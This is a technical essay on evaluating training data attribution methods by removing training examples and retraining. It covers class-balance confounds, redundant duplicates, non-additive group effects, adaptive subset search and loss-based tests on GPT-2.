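BM25's success therefore seems to depend on whether the test query shares words with the training examples BM25 has to find. These results don't show that BM25 would do well at removal on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, or badly on the corrupted ones. Yu and colleagues did retrain on FTRACE-TREX. They replaced the usual loss with one that keeps gradients large for words the model already predicts confidently, which improved the retraining results of every method they tested, by up to 4.9 times. TRAK was one of those methods, so its 34% from 2023 is probably not the best that attribution can do on FTRACE-TREX.

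Different rankings also choose different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the top five training examples from word matching, embeddings and gradients. In the cases it lists, two rankings share one to four of the five. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, because removing any of several different sets of examples can flip the same prediction. Only removing each ranking's top examples and retraining would show that.

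*GUDA* (2026) attributes each generated image to groups of training images. Its neighbour baseline scores each group by its average CLIP similarity to the generated image. This baseline could compete with attribution methods at ordering the top few groups but was typically worse at identifying the most important one. According to the paper, this is because similarity doesn't capture the effect of removing data.

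*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes retrieving the training data that a model represents as most similar to its output, and states that this similarity is not evidence of training influence.

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, raise a different objection to BM25, which is that its scores contain no information about the model and so can't explain why that model gave a particular wrong answer. The objection is sound when the goal is to explain one trained model, because BM25 would give the same list for two models that disagree. It is weaker when the goal is to measure the data's average effect over training runs, as in a removal test. Singla and colleagues' similarity ranking also ignores the model, and it did well on that kind of test.

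Their method uses the model and takes little compute per training example. It trains the finished model for a few steps to do worse on the query, then measures how much the loss on each training example changes, which avoids computing a gradient for each one. The method relies on a symmetry in the influence-function formula, which gives the same score if the query and the training example are swapped.

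Ko and colleagues checked the symmetry in a small convolutional network by deleting groups of training images and retraining. On CIFAR-10, they compared how much deleting a group affected test images with how much adding those test images to the training set affected the group, and found a correlation of 0.86. They deliberately varied the share of wrong labels across groups from 0% to 100%, which made a high correlation easier to get than with ordinary images. They didn't delete the method's own top-ranked examples and retrain, so there is no flip count to compare with that of nearest neighbours.

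## Class balance in the removed set

Removing the top-scored training images can flip a prediction simply because most of them share the query's class. Their removal makes that class rarer, so the retrained classifier predicts it less often. Uniform random removal hardly changes the class shares, so a method that scored images only by whether they share the query's class would still beat it.

Even if the change in class balance causes the flip, the number of examples removed is still an upper bound on the query's data support. The class effect undermines only the further claim that the method found the particular examples the prediction depended on.

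### Scores that follow the label

Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive datamodel weights tend to belong to similar images from the query's own class, and the most negative ones to images from other classes. Datamodels learn this pattern from retrained networks, but a gradient method can produce it without any training. The last-layer score, without the Hessian, is the product of two factors, $e_q^\top e_z$ for the errors and $h_q^\top h_z$ for the features. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Its error vector for any image is then −0.9 at the correct class and 0.1 elsewhere, so

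$$e_q^\top e_z = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if the labels match,} \\ -0.1 & \text{if they differ.} \end{cases}$$

If a network's last hidden layer cannot output negative numbers, the second factor is never negative, so images with the query's label fill the top of the ranking even before training.

Class imbalance in the removed set may explain a result in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025). In a removal test on a three-layer network trained on 500 examples, removing the examples that untrained models scored highest flipped the predictions on more of the 100 queries than random removal did. The paper concludes that untrained models can give meaningful scores. But if the random baseline draws from all classes, a method that uses only the labels might also beat it. If the 500 examples were spread evenly over ten classes, for instance, deleting 25 from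 one class would remove half of that class.

Some evaluations even reward this behaviour. One sanity check requires the most influential training example to come from the predicted class. K and Søgaard consider this check misleading because examples of class B can help a model recognise class A by contrast.

### How far the margin moves

The size of the class effect below comes from a derivation, not from an experiment. Assume that the classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities equal the true chance of each class given the image, in data with the same class shares as the training set. By Bayes' rule, its logits for the query's class $c$ and a rival class $d$ then differ by

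$$\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid d)} + \log\frac{n_c}{n_d},$$

where $n_c$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of training examples in the two classes. Deleting $k$ random members of class $c$ leaves the first term alone and changes the second by

$$\log\frac{n_c-k}{n_c} = \log\left(1-\frac{k}{n_c}\right).$$

The change in class balance shifts the logit of the class that loses examples by the log of the fraction kept. The margin shifts by the same amount as long as the rival class loses no examples. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) uses the same identity to correct classifiers trained on data in which a few classes hold most of the examples. It adds to each logit the log of the ratio of the class's new share to its old share.

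The table shows the formula's results for CIFAR-10, the FashionMNIST subsets used in two removal tests, and RTE, which has about 2,500 training pairs in two nearly equal classes.

| Task | Examples in the query's class | 100 deleted | 250 deleted | 500 deleted | 1,280 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.30 |
| FashionMNIST, 25% subset | 1,500 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.41 | −1.92 |
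| RTE | about 1,250 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.51 | not possible |
| FashionMNIST, 10% subset | about 600 | −0.18 | −0.54 | −1.79 | not possible |

On CIFAR-10, the shift from class imbalance is too small to matter for most queries. A query with a margin of 3 would flip from the class effect alone only after 4,751 of the 5,000 images in its class were removed. Datamodels flip about half of the queries with 250 deletions, and the class effect, a shift of 0.05 in the margin, can account only for queries whose margin was already almost zero. On the smaller FashionMNIST subset, 500 deletions divide the odds of the query's class by six, which is enough to flip many moderately confident predictions without any attribution.

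Each automobile in the training set contributes to the margin by making its class more common, and an attribution method is right to credit it for that. With 5,000 automobiles, each contributes about 0.0002. This contribution is the same for all of them, so it is no reason to rank one automobile above another.

### Where the derivation can fail

The formula assumes that the deleted examples are typical of their class, but the top-scored examples in a good ranking are not. Suppose the network's prediction for our photograph depends mainly on 400 automobiles and 20 trucks that resemble it. Deleting 250 random automobiles removes about 20 of the 400, and the log odds of automobile over truck among the lookalikes fall by 0.05, as the formula predicts. Deleting 250 of the 400 lowers them by 0.98, and a removal test is supposed to detect this difference.

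The formula also assumes that the network learns the class as well from the remaining examples as from the full set. Random subsets give a rough idea of how much accuracy drops with fewer examples, because they keep the classes nearly balanced. Ilyas and colleagues' networks reached 93.0% accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10 and 91.8% when trained on random 75% subsets. Deleting 1,280 images from one class removes about a quarter of it, so the network probably learns that class somewhat less well, in addition to the shift of 0.30.

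Whether a network learns class shares from the raw counts is less certain. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* calculates the push on each class's output weights at the start of training, when every class has the same probability and the same average features. The push is proportional to the number of classes times the class size, minus the size of the training set. With balanced classes this is zero. Without 250 CIFAR-10 automobiles it is

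$$10\times 4{,}750 - 49{,}750 = -2{,}250$$

for automobiles and +250 for every other class, so the network starts to turn away from the smaller class immediately. The calculation says little about the end of training, when the probabilities are no longer equal.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that class frequencies are the right correction only if the network has accurately learned the probability of each class given the image. It instead estimates each class's effective share from the network's predictions. *Rethinking Class Imbalance in Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that the usual correction also relies on every class's features having the same covariance, and notes that it assumes clean data.

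Overconfidence is a smaller problem. If a network inflates all its log odds by the same factor, the shift and the margin both grow by that factor, so the same queries flip.

### Random members of the same class

Same-class random removal addresses the confound directly. Ilyas and colleagues put the training images of the query's class in a fixed random order and delete the first $k$, so each larger removed set contains the smaller ones. Deleting 600 images this way flipped fewer than a fifth of the queries. The derivation predicts a shift of only −0.13 here, so the weak result is expected. Bae and colleagues used the same kind of baseline for SOURCE, and the baseline matters more in their FashionMNIST and RTE tests.

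Yang, Jain and Wallace deleted between 50 and 3,000 of 6,920 movie reviews, choosing them by their influence scores, by other rankings or at random. Deleting the reviews chosen by their scores changed the predicted probabilities most. About 3,600 of the reviews are positive, and a ranking that deleted 3,000 of those would cut the odds of "positive" to a sixth of their original value. By the derivation, that alone would lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.6. Uniformly random deletion keeps the class shares about the same, so when many reviews are deleted, the gap between the influence scores and random deletion reflects class balance as well as attribution.

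The same-class control is too strong when a method also deletes examples from other classes. Suppose a method deletes 200 shirts and 50 coats for a shirt in the 10% FashionMNIST subset, and coats are the closest rival class. Losing the coats partly offsets losing the shirts, and the predicted shift is −0.32. Deleting 250 random shirts gives −0.54, so the control starts with an advantage of 0.22. A fairer control would delete 200 random shirts and 50 random coats.

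Another way to equalise the shift is to let every method choose only from the query's class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* does this to offset the tendency of some methods to favour that class. All methods then shrink the class equally at a given $k$, so any difference between them must come from which members they chose. Each method's flip count still includes the effect of shrinking the class. The restriction also penalises a method that correctly finds helpful examples in other classes, such as the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish.

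### Equal deletions from every class

If a method chose 250 images from one CIFAR-10 class, also deleting 250 random images from each of the other nine restores the balance exactly. But the test then deletes 2,500 images, 5% of the training set, and a flip shows only that the support has at most 2,500 images. In the 10% FashionMNIST subset, the same rule would delete about 42% of the data, and it would be hard to tell whether a query flipped because of the chosen examples or because the network had become worse at everything.

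Deleting images from other classes can also help the query. If some of the deleted trucks resemble our automobile, removing them raises its margin and hides part of the drop caused by deleting the images the method selected. Averaging over several random choices of trucks reduces the noise from this effect but requires more training runs.

### Reweighting, refilling and correcting the logit

Reweighting keeps the deletions at 250 and multiplies the loss on each remaining automobile by 5,000/4,750, or 1.05. In the 10% FashionMNIST subset, the factor would be 1.71. This restores the class's total weight, but it also gives more weight to the remaining images that resemble the query, which partly undoes the removal. Reweighting may also stop working late in training, because a network that fits nearly every image has losses close to zero, and multiplying them by 1.71 changes little.

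Refilling replaces the deleted automobiles with new ones from a reserve held back from the start. It preserves the class shares, the size of the training set and the number of training steps. However, the new images may have the same effect on the model as the deleted ones, in which case the test measures whether the deleted images were replaceable. A flip after refilling also doesn't give an upper bound on the data support, which is defined by removing images without adding any. If the effects of deletions add up, subtracting the result of same-class random removal gives much the same information as refilling with typical images, without adding anything to the training set.

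After a deletion of $k$ examples, the researcher can correct for class balance without further training by adding $\log\frac{n_c}{n_c-k}$ to the logit of the query's class and recomputing the margin. Some methods for imbalanced data build such a correction into the training loss instead. In the simplified setting of *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), which concerns models with more parameters than they need to fit the data, this is equivalent to training normally and then changing the classifier's biases. The correction depends on every assumption of the derivation, so it is best reported alongside the uncorrected margin. If a query flips only under the uncorrected margin, the change in class shares probably caused the flip.

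The least demanding remedy is to report how many examples each method deleted from each class. It separates nothing by itself, but it lets a reader work out the predicted shift, which for a closest rival $d$ is

$$\log\left(1-\frac{k_c}{n_c}\right) - \log\left(1-\frac{k_d}{n_d}\right),$$

where $k_c$ and $k_d$ are the numbers deleted from the two classes. If two methods differ by far more than their predicted shifts, class balance is an unlikely explanation.

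### Classes that start out unequal

When the training data is imbalanced, deleting the same number of examples can have a large or small effect, depending on the predicted class. Yang, Jain and Wallace's hate-speech dataset has 9,632 training examples, of which about 1,060 (11%) are hate speech. Deleting 250 of the hate-speech examples lowers the log odds of "hate speech" in the training set by 0.27, while deleting 250 of the other examples raises them by 0.03. If a method flips more predictions of the rare class, the reason may simply be that the class is small.

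They also lowered the decision threshold to 0.25 because of this imbalance, choosing the value that gave the best F1 score on the training set. F1 combines the share of hate-speech examples a classifier finds with the share of its hate-speech predictions that are correct. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a classifier that never predicted hate speech would score about 89%, compared with 87% for the word-count model.

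Lowering the classification threshold partly corrects for class imbalance. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect as adding $\log 3$, or 1.10, to the log odds of hate speech, while a full correction would take about 2.09. The threshold also determines which examples a removal test has to delete to flip a prediction. Suppose a post has a predicted probability of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.25, the model labels it hate speech, and deleting about 530 hate speech examples would flip the label. At 0.5, the model labels it harmless, and flipping the label would take about 2,860 deletions from the harmless class. Choosing the threshold again after each deletion may offset part of the shift, so a removal test on imbalanced data should report whether the threshold stayed fixed.

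In the essay task, only about 1,170 of the 11,678 training essays belong to the top-scoring class. Yang, Jain and Wallace's algorithms returned a set for a similar share of test essays, about a tenth. One explanation is that the search worked mainly on essays that the model placed in the top class, where each deletion changes the class share about nine times as much as a deletion from the larger class. This can't fully explain the result, because in one of their examples the model placed an essay about a cyclist below the top class, and removing a single training essay reversed the prediction. Counting the returned sets separately for each predicted class would test the explanation.

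### An experiment on balance alone

No published removal test seems to vary class balance while holding everything else fixed. Same-class baselines and restricted candidate pools come closest, but both control for the class effect without measuring it.

Measuring the effect of class balance would take little compute, because random deletions don't depend on the query and the same networks can be used for every test image. On CIFAR-10, a researcher could delete $k$ random images from one class and train 20 networks, drawing a new random set for each. With ten classes and four values of $k$, this takes 800 runs, or under eight hours on one GPU at 34 seconds per run. Another 80 runs would cover deleting $k$ images from every class at once, which removes as many images from each class but keeps the classes equal in size. The difference in margin between the two kinds of deletion estimates the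 effect of balance, though it also includes any damage to the rival classes from losing their own images in the second.

This experiment would be more informative on the 10% FashionMNIST subset, where the predicted shift at 250 deletions is −0.54, about ten times as large as on CIFAR-10. A measured difference near −0.54 would support correcting the logit by formula. A difference much closer to zero would mean that the networks are less sensitive to class shares than a calibrated classifier, so the formula would overcorrect.

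## Redundant examples and joint effects

Top-$k$ removal deletes the examples with the highest individual scores, so it can miss a small set that has a large effect only when removed together. Suppose a query has a margin of 1.0. Two training images are duplicates, and deleting either one lowers the margin by just 0.05 because the network can still learn from the other copy. Deleting both lowers it by 1.3. Two unrelated images lower the margin by 0.2 each, regardless of which other images are deleted.

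| Deleted images | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| One duplicate | 0.95 |
| The two unrelated images | 0.6 |
| Both duplicates | −0.3 |
| All four | −0.7 |

A method that scores each image's individual effect perfectly ranks the unrelated images above the duplicates. With $k=2$, removing its two top-ranked images and retraining leaves the margin at 0.6, so the query's prediction doesn't change, even though removing a different pair would flip it.

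The search may never reach the duplicates. If deleting each of twenty more images lowers the margin by 0.06, those images rank between the unrelated pair and the duplicates. The query then flips after 13 deletions, since $0.4 + 11\times0.06 = 1.06$, with both duplicates still in the training set. Thirteen is a valid upper bound on the support size, but it is more than six times the true size. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because the scores here are already exact. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that deleting an example removes only the information unique to it, while the information it shares remains in related examples.

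### Additivity and its two failures

Effects are *additive* if deleting a group lowers the margin by the sum of what its members would lower it by alone. Writing $\Delta(R)$ for the drop in expected margin after deleting $R$, this means

$$\Delta(R) = \sum_{z\in R}\Delta(\{z\}).$$

Datamodels and influence functions are built to predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the predicted effects of removing each one. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that influence functions do this because they use a first-order approximation, and that the actual effects measured by retraining need not be additive.

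*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that additivity fails. In *amplification*, deleting a group does much more than the individual effects suggest, as with the duplicates (1.3 against 0.1). In *cancellation*, deleting a group does less than deleting only some of its members.

Hu and colleagues work these out for linear regression, where exact formulas exist. The *leverage* $h$ of an observation is how far the fitted value at that observation moves when its label moves by one. If the influence function predicts that deleting an observation changes the query's prediction by $v$, the true change is $v/(1-h)$. If the dataset holds $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, deleting all of them changes the prediction by $cv/(1-ch)$. The ratio of the group's effect to the effect of one copy is therefore

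$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

which always exceeds $c$ and grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$.

Our duplicates have a ratio of 26, which requires each copy to have a leverage of $h=0.48$. That is extreme, because the two copies then almost alone determine the fit at that point. Larger groups need far less leverage per copy. Forty copies with a leverage of 0.02 each have a joint effect 4.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

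For two different observations $i$ and $j$ with individual effects $A_i$ and $A_j$, the joint effect is

$$\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(A_i+A_j) + h_{ij}\,C}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

The *cross-leverage* $h_{ij}$ is how far the fitted value at one observation moves when the other's label moves by one. A large cross-leverage shrinks the denominator, which inflates the joint effect. $C$ combines each observation's residual with the other's pull on the query, and if $h_{ij}C$ is negative, the effects partly cancel. For example, suppose two observations have leverages of 0.2, a cross-leverage of −0.1, and individual effects of 0.30 and 0.05. If the observation with the smaller effect has three times the other's residual, deleting both has an effect of only 0.24.

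In a removal test, this kind of cancellation would make the margin rise as $k$ grows. Bisection and the fitted curve that never rises both assume that the margin doesn't rise.

### How well summed scores predict group effects

Additivity can fail badly in principle, but Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that summed influence scores worked surprisingly well on real data. They fitted logistic regression to five datasets of hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each holding between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the approximation do as badly as possible, they chose mostly coherent groups, whose members shared a feature value, formed a cluster, belonged to one class, or all had a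 large influence on the same test example.

They retrained without each group and compared the actual effects with the summed scores. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums mostly had the right sign but were too small. This held for changes in test predictions, but for test loss only when the loss went up.

The underestimation arises mainly because an influence function uses the Hessian of the full dataset, including the examples to be deleted. Koh and colleagues recomputed the Hessian without the group and took a single Newton step. On most of the datasets, the result was very close to that of retraining. The correction is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble the deleted ones. The underestimation may also explain why the one-pass search in logistic regression returned sets that were too large, since the search adds too many examples when the estimates are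 too small.

Koh and colleagues also showed that a high correlation isn't guaranteed. They built synthetic data on which the summed scores and the Newton estimates had opposite signs for some groups. In another construction, deleting copies of single points was enough to make the correlation low. They could not explain why the correlation is so much higher on real datasets, and left open whether it is also high for neural networks.

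The correlations are weaker evidence for top-$k$ removal than they look. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and bigger groups tend to have bigger effects, so even a crude method would order many of them correctly. A removal test also requires finding the most damaging set of a given size among all possible sets, which is harder than ordering 1,700 given groups. Hu and colleagues make the related point that influence estimates for single observations can correlate strongly with the true effects and still be wrong about the extreme cases, which matter most in a search for the most influential examples.

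### When greedy choice fails

Hu and colleagues define *most influential subset selection* as finding at most $k$ training examples whose removal changes a chosen output the most. Most existing algorithms score every example once and take the top $k$. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in linear regression even for $k=1$, because influence functions underestimate the effect of removing high-leverage observations more than the effect of removing others. Scoring by exact individual effects instead gives the correct subset whenever all cross-leverages are zero, but a single non-zero cross-leverage can be enough to make it fail.

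The alternative is an adaptive search, which Kuschnig and colleagues had proposed for linear regression in 2021:

1. Fit the model and score every remaining example.
2. Delete the example with the highest score.
3. Refit, rescore, and repeat until $k$ examples are gone.

Hu and colleagues prove that recomputing the scores after each deletion handles cancellation when $k=2$, provided that the best pair includes the most influential single example. The new scores measure what each further deletion adds, so the search avoids an example whose removal would undo some of the first deletion's effect. They did not extend the proof beyond pairs.

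Adaptive search can still fail on duplicates. In the opening example, it deletes the two unrelated images first and cannot restore them. With the twenty extra images, it flips the query after 13 deletions, the same number as the one-pass search. Adaptive search helps once one member of a redundant group has been deleted. Suppose the two copies differ slightly, so that one has an individual effect of 0.07 and the other 0.01. Adaptive search deletes the unrelated pair and then the stronger copy, which raises the weaker copy's effect above 1.2. The query flips after four deletions, compared with 12 for the one-pass search.

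Hu and colleagues compared the two searches on a linear regression predicting concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits. In all three tasks, adaptive search caused a larger average change at every $k$ and beat the one-pass search on more of the test points. They averaged the neural network results over five training runs.

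Removing images one at a time takes a lot of compute. Removing 250 from CIFAR-10, with five networks trained at each step, takes 1,250 training runs per query, or about 12 hours on one GPU at the 34 seconds per run assumed earlier, not counting the time to compute scores. Hu and colleagues used approximations that take less compute for their own network. The iterative algorithm of Yang, Jain and Wallace avoids refitting, but it can only shorten the first list, so it would also miss duplicates that the first pass left out.

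#### Adding pairwise terms

Another approach estimates the interactions directly. For identical copies in linear regression, the true effect is the influence estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-ch} = 1 + ch + (ch)^2 + \cdots$$

An influence function keeps only the 1. The second-order estimate, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Hu and colleagues recommend, also keeps $ch$. For forty copies with a leverage of 0.02, the multiplier should be 5, but the second-order estimate gives 1.8. That is higher than the sum of the individual scores, but it still leaves out most of the group's effect.

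Basu's method refines the estimate of how far the parameters move. Heo and colleagues instead account for the curvature of the output that the researcher is tracking, such as the loss on a test example, which adds a term for every pair of examples in the group. In logistic regression, this term is positive for two similar examples with the same label, meaning that they are redundant, and negative for two similar examples with different labels. Their estimates tracked the results of retraining without whole groups better than summed influence scores did on six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9.

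The extra term would not help with the duplicates in a linear classifier, though. The margin there is a linear function of the parameters as long as the closest rival class stays the same, so it has no curvature and the term is zero. All of the amplification in Hu and colleagues' formulas comes from the change in the parameters.

### Subset size in datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels can detect some redundancy even though they are additive, because they learn from networks that lack many examples at once. The weight of an image is roughly the average difference it makes across the random subsets. If each subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, one duplicate is present alongside the other with probability $\alpha$ and makes a difference of 0.05. Otherwise it is the only copy and makes a difference of 1.25. Its weight is therefore about

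$$0.05\,\alpha + 1.25\,(1-\alpha).$$

With random halves this is 0.65, well above the 0.2 of the unrelated images, so top-2 removal by datamodel weight flips the query.

Random subsets containing half the training data are still too large to reveal the effect of larger redundant groups. Suppose ten near-copies support the query, any one of them is enough, and deleting all ten lowers the margin by 1.3. A copy then matters only in subsets that contain none of the other nine, so its weight is about $1.3(1-\alpha)^9$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data in each subset. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that is about 0.0025.

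| Share of the data in each subset | Weight of each of two duplicates | Weight of each of ten near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.17 | practically 0 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 0.50 |

Ilyas and colleagues observed this effect on CIFAR-10. For one test image, a datamodel fitted on random 10% subsets ranked a set of near-duplicates highest, while one fitted on random 50% subsets missed them. They give the example of an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. A large subset always contains enough similar photographs for the network to classify it correctly, so the datamodel gives no single one much weight.

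For other test images, the 50% datamodel found similar training images that the 10% datamodel missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens when a prediction depends on a few unusual images. In a 10% subset, most of the training set is missing, so the datamodel spreads the credit over many absent images and may not isolate the few that matter. Small subsets also require more training runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets and 300,000 on 50% subsets.

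The larger weights are useful for ranking, but their sum can be badly wrong. If ten near-copies each have a weight of 0.50, the predicted drop from removing them all is 5, while the true drop is 1.3. For a query with a margin of 1.0, the shortcut of adding up weights until they reach the margin would stop after two copies, and the other eight would keep the prediction correct.

TRAK also averages over networks trained on random subsets, so some of them are trained on one duplicate without the other. By the same reasoning, training on random halves of the data should help TRAK with pairs of duplicates but hardly at all with groups of ten. Averaging also reduces training noise, so TRAK's improvement with more networks doesn't show how much redundancy it detects.

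### Redundant queries

Redundancy also affects what a removal test can measure, even when every method ranks the examples well. The test must delete at least 991 of the 1,000 near-identical photographs supporting the query before the model misclassifies it, whatever the ranking. The query therefore stays correctly classified under both good and bad methods unless $k$ is very large.

The share of queries flipped at small $k$ therefore depends on the fragile queries. Ilyas and colleagues could flip about a fifth of their CIFAR-10 queries with fewer than 40 deletions, so a comparison at $k=40$ gives little information about how methods handle the other four-fifths. Differences between methods also shrink on a more redundant dataset, because fewer queries can flip. Suppose one method flips 60% of the queries that can flip within the tested sizes, and another flips 40%. If 50 of 100 queries can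 flip, the methods flip 30 and 20. If only ten can, they flip 6 and 4, a gap that training noise could easily produce.

Measuring the drop in margin doesn't solve this. If ten near-copies support a query and any one of them is enough to preserve the margin, removing a method's top-ranked examples lowers the margin no more when they include nine of the copies than when they include none.

#### Near-copies of the query

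Duplication can also occur between the test and training sets, which makes some queries easy for similarity methods. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten training images with the largest datamodel weights and asked whether any showed the same scene as the test image. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers marked at least one training image as a match. Many of these pairs were near-duplicates. The true share could be higher, because the workers only saw training images that datamodels had selected.

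For queries with near-copies in the training set, a visual search would probably rank those copies first without any information about the classifier. Whether deleting them flips the prediction depends on what else supports it. The photograph of a plane on a blue sky may have a near-copy in the training set and hundreds of other images that support the prediction just as well. If the near-copies are the only strong support, though, deleting the most similar images flips the prediction after very few deletions. In the comparison by Singla and colleagues, similarity flipped 23 of 100 queries with fewer than 500 deletions. If about ten of the 100 had near-copies, they could account for up to ten of those flips, though the real number may be much smaller.

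Datamodels can do better than a similarity search when the training set contains near-copies. Ilyas and colleagues also looked for training images taken near the location of each test image in Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite photographs with known coordinates. Datamodels found more of these images than a nearest-neighbour search in a pretrained network's representation did.

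### Fifty documents for one fact

Yu and colleagues varied redundancy in the language-model experiments with invented facts. In one task, each fact was a new function that always returns the same value. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 50 such facts, writing between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured what share of the $N$ documents a method ranked highest were written for that fact. A random ranking would score 2% at every $N$.

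As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the score for EK-FAC influence functions fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout, while word matching remained strong. Repetition changed along with redundancy. Every model had about 1,000 training steps, so it was trained on each document 200 times at $N=1$ but only four times at $N=50$.

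These are retrieval scores, and a removal test on the same models might give a very different comparison. With $N=50$, deleting the 50 documents that EK-FAC ranks highest would leave about 28 that state the fact, and deleting TRAK's would leave more than 45. Five documents per fact were enough for the models to answer every test question correctly, and a single document gave 89% accuracy. Probably neither removal would change the answer, so the two methods would score the same in a test at $k=50$ even though EK-FAC found several times as many of the right documents.

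Retrieval has the opposite weakness. When 50 documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them barely changes the model. A method that estimated individual deletions perfectly would score all 50 near zero, and training noise could rank them below unrelated documents.

Yu and colleagues blame the falling scores mainly on *dilution*. The evidence for a fact sits in a few words of a document, and averaging over the whole document weakens its signal. The usual training loss makes this worse, because its gradient for a word is multiplied by $1-p$ when the model predicts that word with probability $p$. At $p=0.99$, only a hundredth of the gradient remains. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document. In one model with 50 documents per fact and added distractor documents, this raised the retrieval score of a plain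 dot product of gradients from 0.01 to 1.00. So redundancy alone does not make the supporting documents hard to find.

### Deduplicating, stratifying and removing groups

Deleting near-copies from the training set before the test reduces redundancy, but the test then measures the queries' support in a different training set. A duplicate detector also misses copies that fall outside its threshold. Duplicates had already been removed from Functional Map of the World, yet Ilyas and colleagues found that about 20% of its test images lay within a quarter mile of a training image. When the concern is copies of the queries themselves, it is simpler to leave the training set unchanged and report results with and without the affected queries.

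Stratifying means comparing methods separately on queries with small and large supports. The true support sizes are unknown, so the groups have to be based on upper bounds. If those bounds come from one of the competing methods, the comparison favours that method, because the "small support" group contains the queries on which it happened to do well. Using the size of the smallest set found by any method as the bound treats the methods equally. Queries that no method flips form their own group, where only the drop in margin can distinguish the methods.

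Removing whole groups handles the opening example most directly. If a researcher first clusters the training images and treats the two duplicates as one unit, the unit has an effect of 1.3, or 0.65 per image, and ranks ahead of the unrelated images at 0.2. The effect is divided by the number of images because large clusters would otherwise rank highest on size alone.

The individual scores in the unit add up to only 0.10, so its joint effect has to be measured by retraining or estimated with a correction such as the Newton step. Retraining is practical if the clusters don't depend on the query, because the same networks can then be used for every query. Leaving out each of 100 clusters in turn and training 20 networks each time takes 2,000 runs, or about 19 hours on one GPU.

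Removing groups of examples again raises the problem of class balance. In the chemical and disease data, Koh and colleagues grouped examples by the rule that had labelled them, and each rule assigned only one label. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the change in class balance when a large group is removed. Clusters of similar images tend to come from a single class, so they need the same-class control too. Clustering also misses redundancy that its similarity measure can't detect, and two images may have the same effect on a network without looking alike.

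## Language and image-generating models, where there is no label to flip

A classifier's prediction flips when its margin crosses zero. Language models and image generators have no such threshold, so a removal test has to measure how much their output changes. For language models, researchers usually track the loss on the query, a passage of text. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives the passage's tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing text that supported the passage should raise this loss. For image generators, researchers have the retrained model generate the query image again from the same random noise and measure how much the new image differs from the original.

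Some tasks have outcomes that can be counted, much like flipped labels. On FTRACE-TREX, Park and colleagues could count wrong answers because every fact has a known answer. For a behaviour such as refusing a request, a researcher can count how many replies change. For an open-ended passage, a researcher can measure only the loss.

### Judging a rise in loss

Deleting almost any large set of training text raises the loss somewhat, because the model has less to learn from. Suppose a passage has a loss of 3.00, and deleting the 10,000 sequences that a method ranks highest raises it to 3.05. If deleting 10,000 random sequences raises it to 3.04, the ranking accounts for only 0.01 of the rise. A flipped label at least shows that the prediction changed, but a rise of 0.05 is hard to interpret without a random deletion of the same size for comparison.

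The control has to match the number of training steps as well as the number of examples. If the number of epochs (passes through the data) stays fixed, deleting a quarter of the data also removes a quarter of the updates, and fewer updates usually lead to a higher loss.

Averaging over tokens can also hide the change we care about. Suppose a 512-token passage contains one name that the model learned from a few documents. If deleting them cuts the probability of that name from 0.9 to 0.01, the model has practically lost the fact, but the average loss rises by only

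$$\frac{\ln(0.9/0.01)}{512} \approx 0.009.$$

A large increase in loss on a few tokens and a slight drop in fluency across all 512 tokens can raise the total loss by the same amount. Measuring the loss only on the tokens of interest separates the two cases.

### Top and bottom removal in GPT-2

*LoRIF* tests both single and group removal on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. It introduces a form of influence function that compresses each training example's gradient twice. LoGRA, the main competing method, compresses it once, so it needs more storage to keep the same amount of detail.

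The single-removal test is the leave-one-out check with 50 deletions and 50 seeds. The experimenters chose the 50 training sequences at random before computing any scores, and removed each one from its batch without shifting the later batches. For each of 487 validation passages, they computed the rank correlation between the 50 sequences' scores and the measured changes in loss. The average correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Because the deleted sequences were random, this result is little evidence about the top of either ranking.

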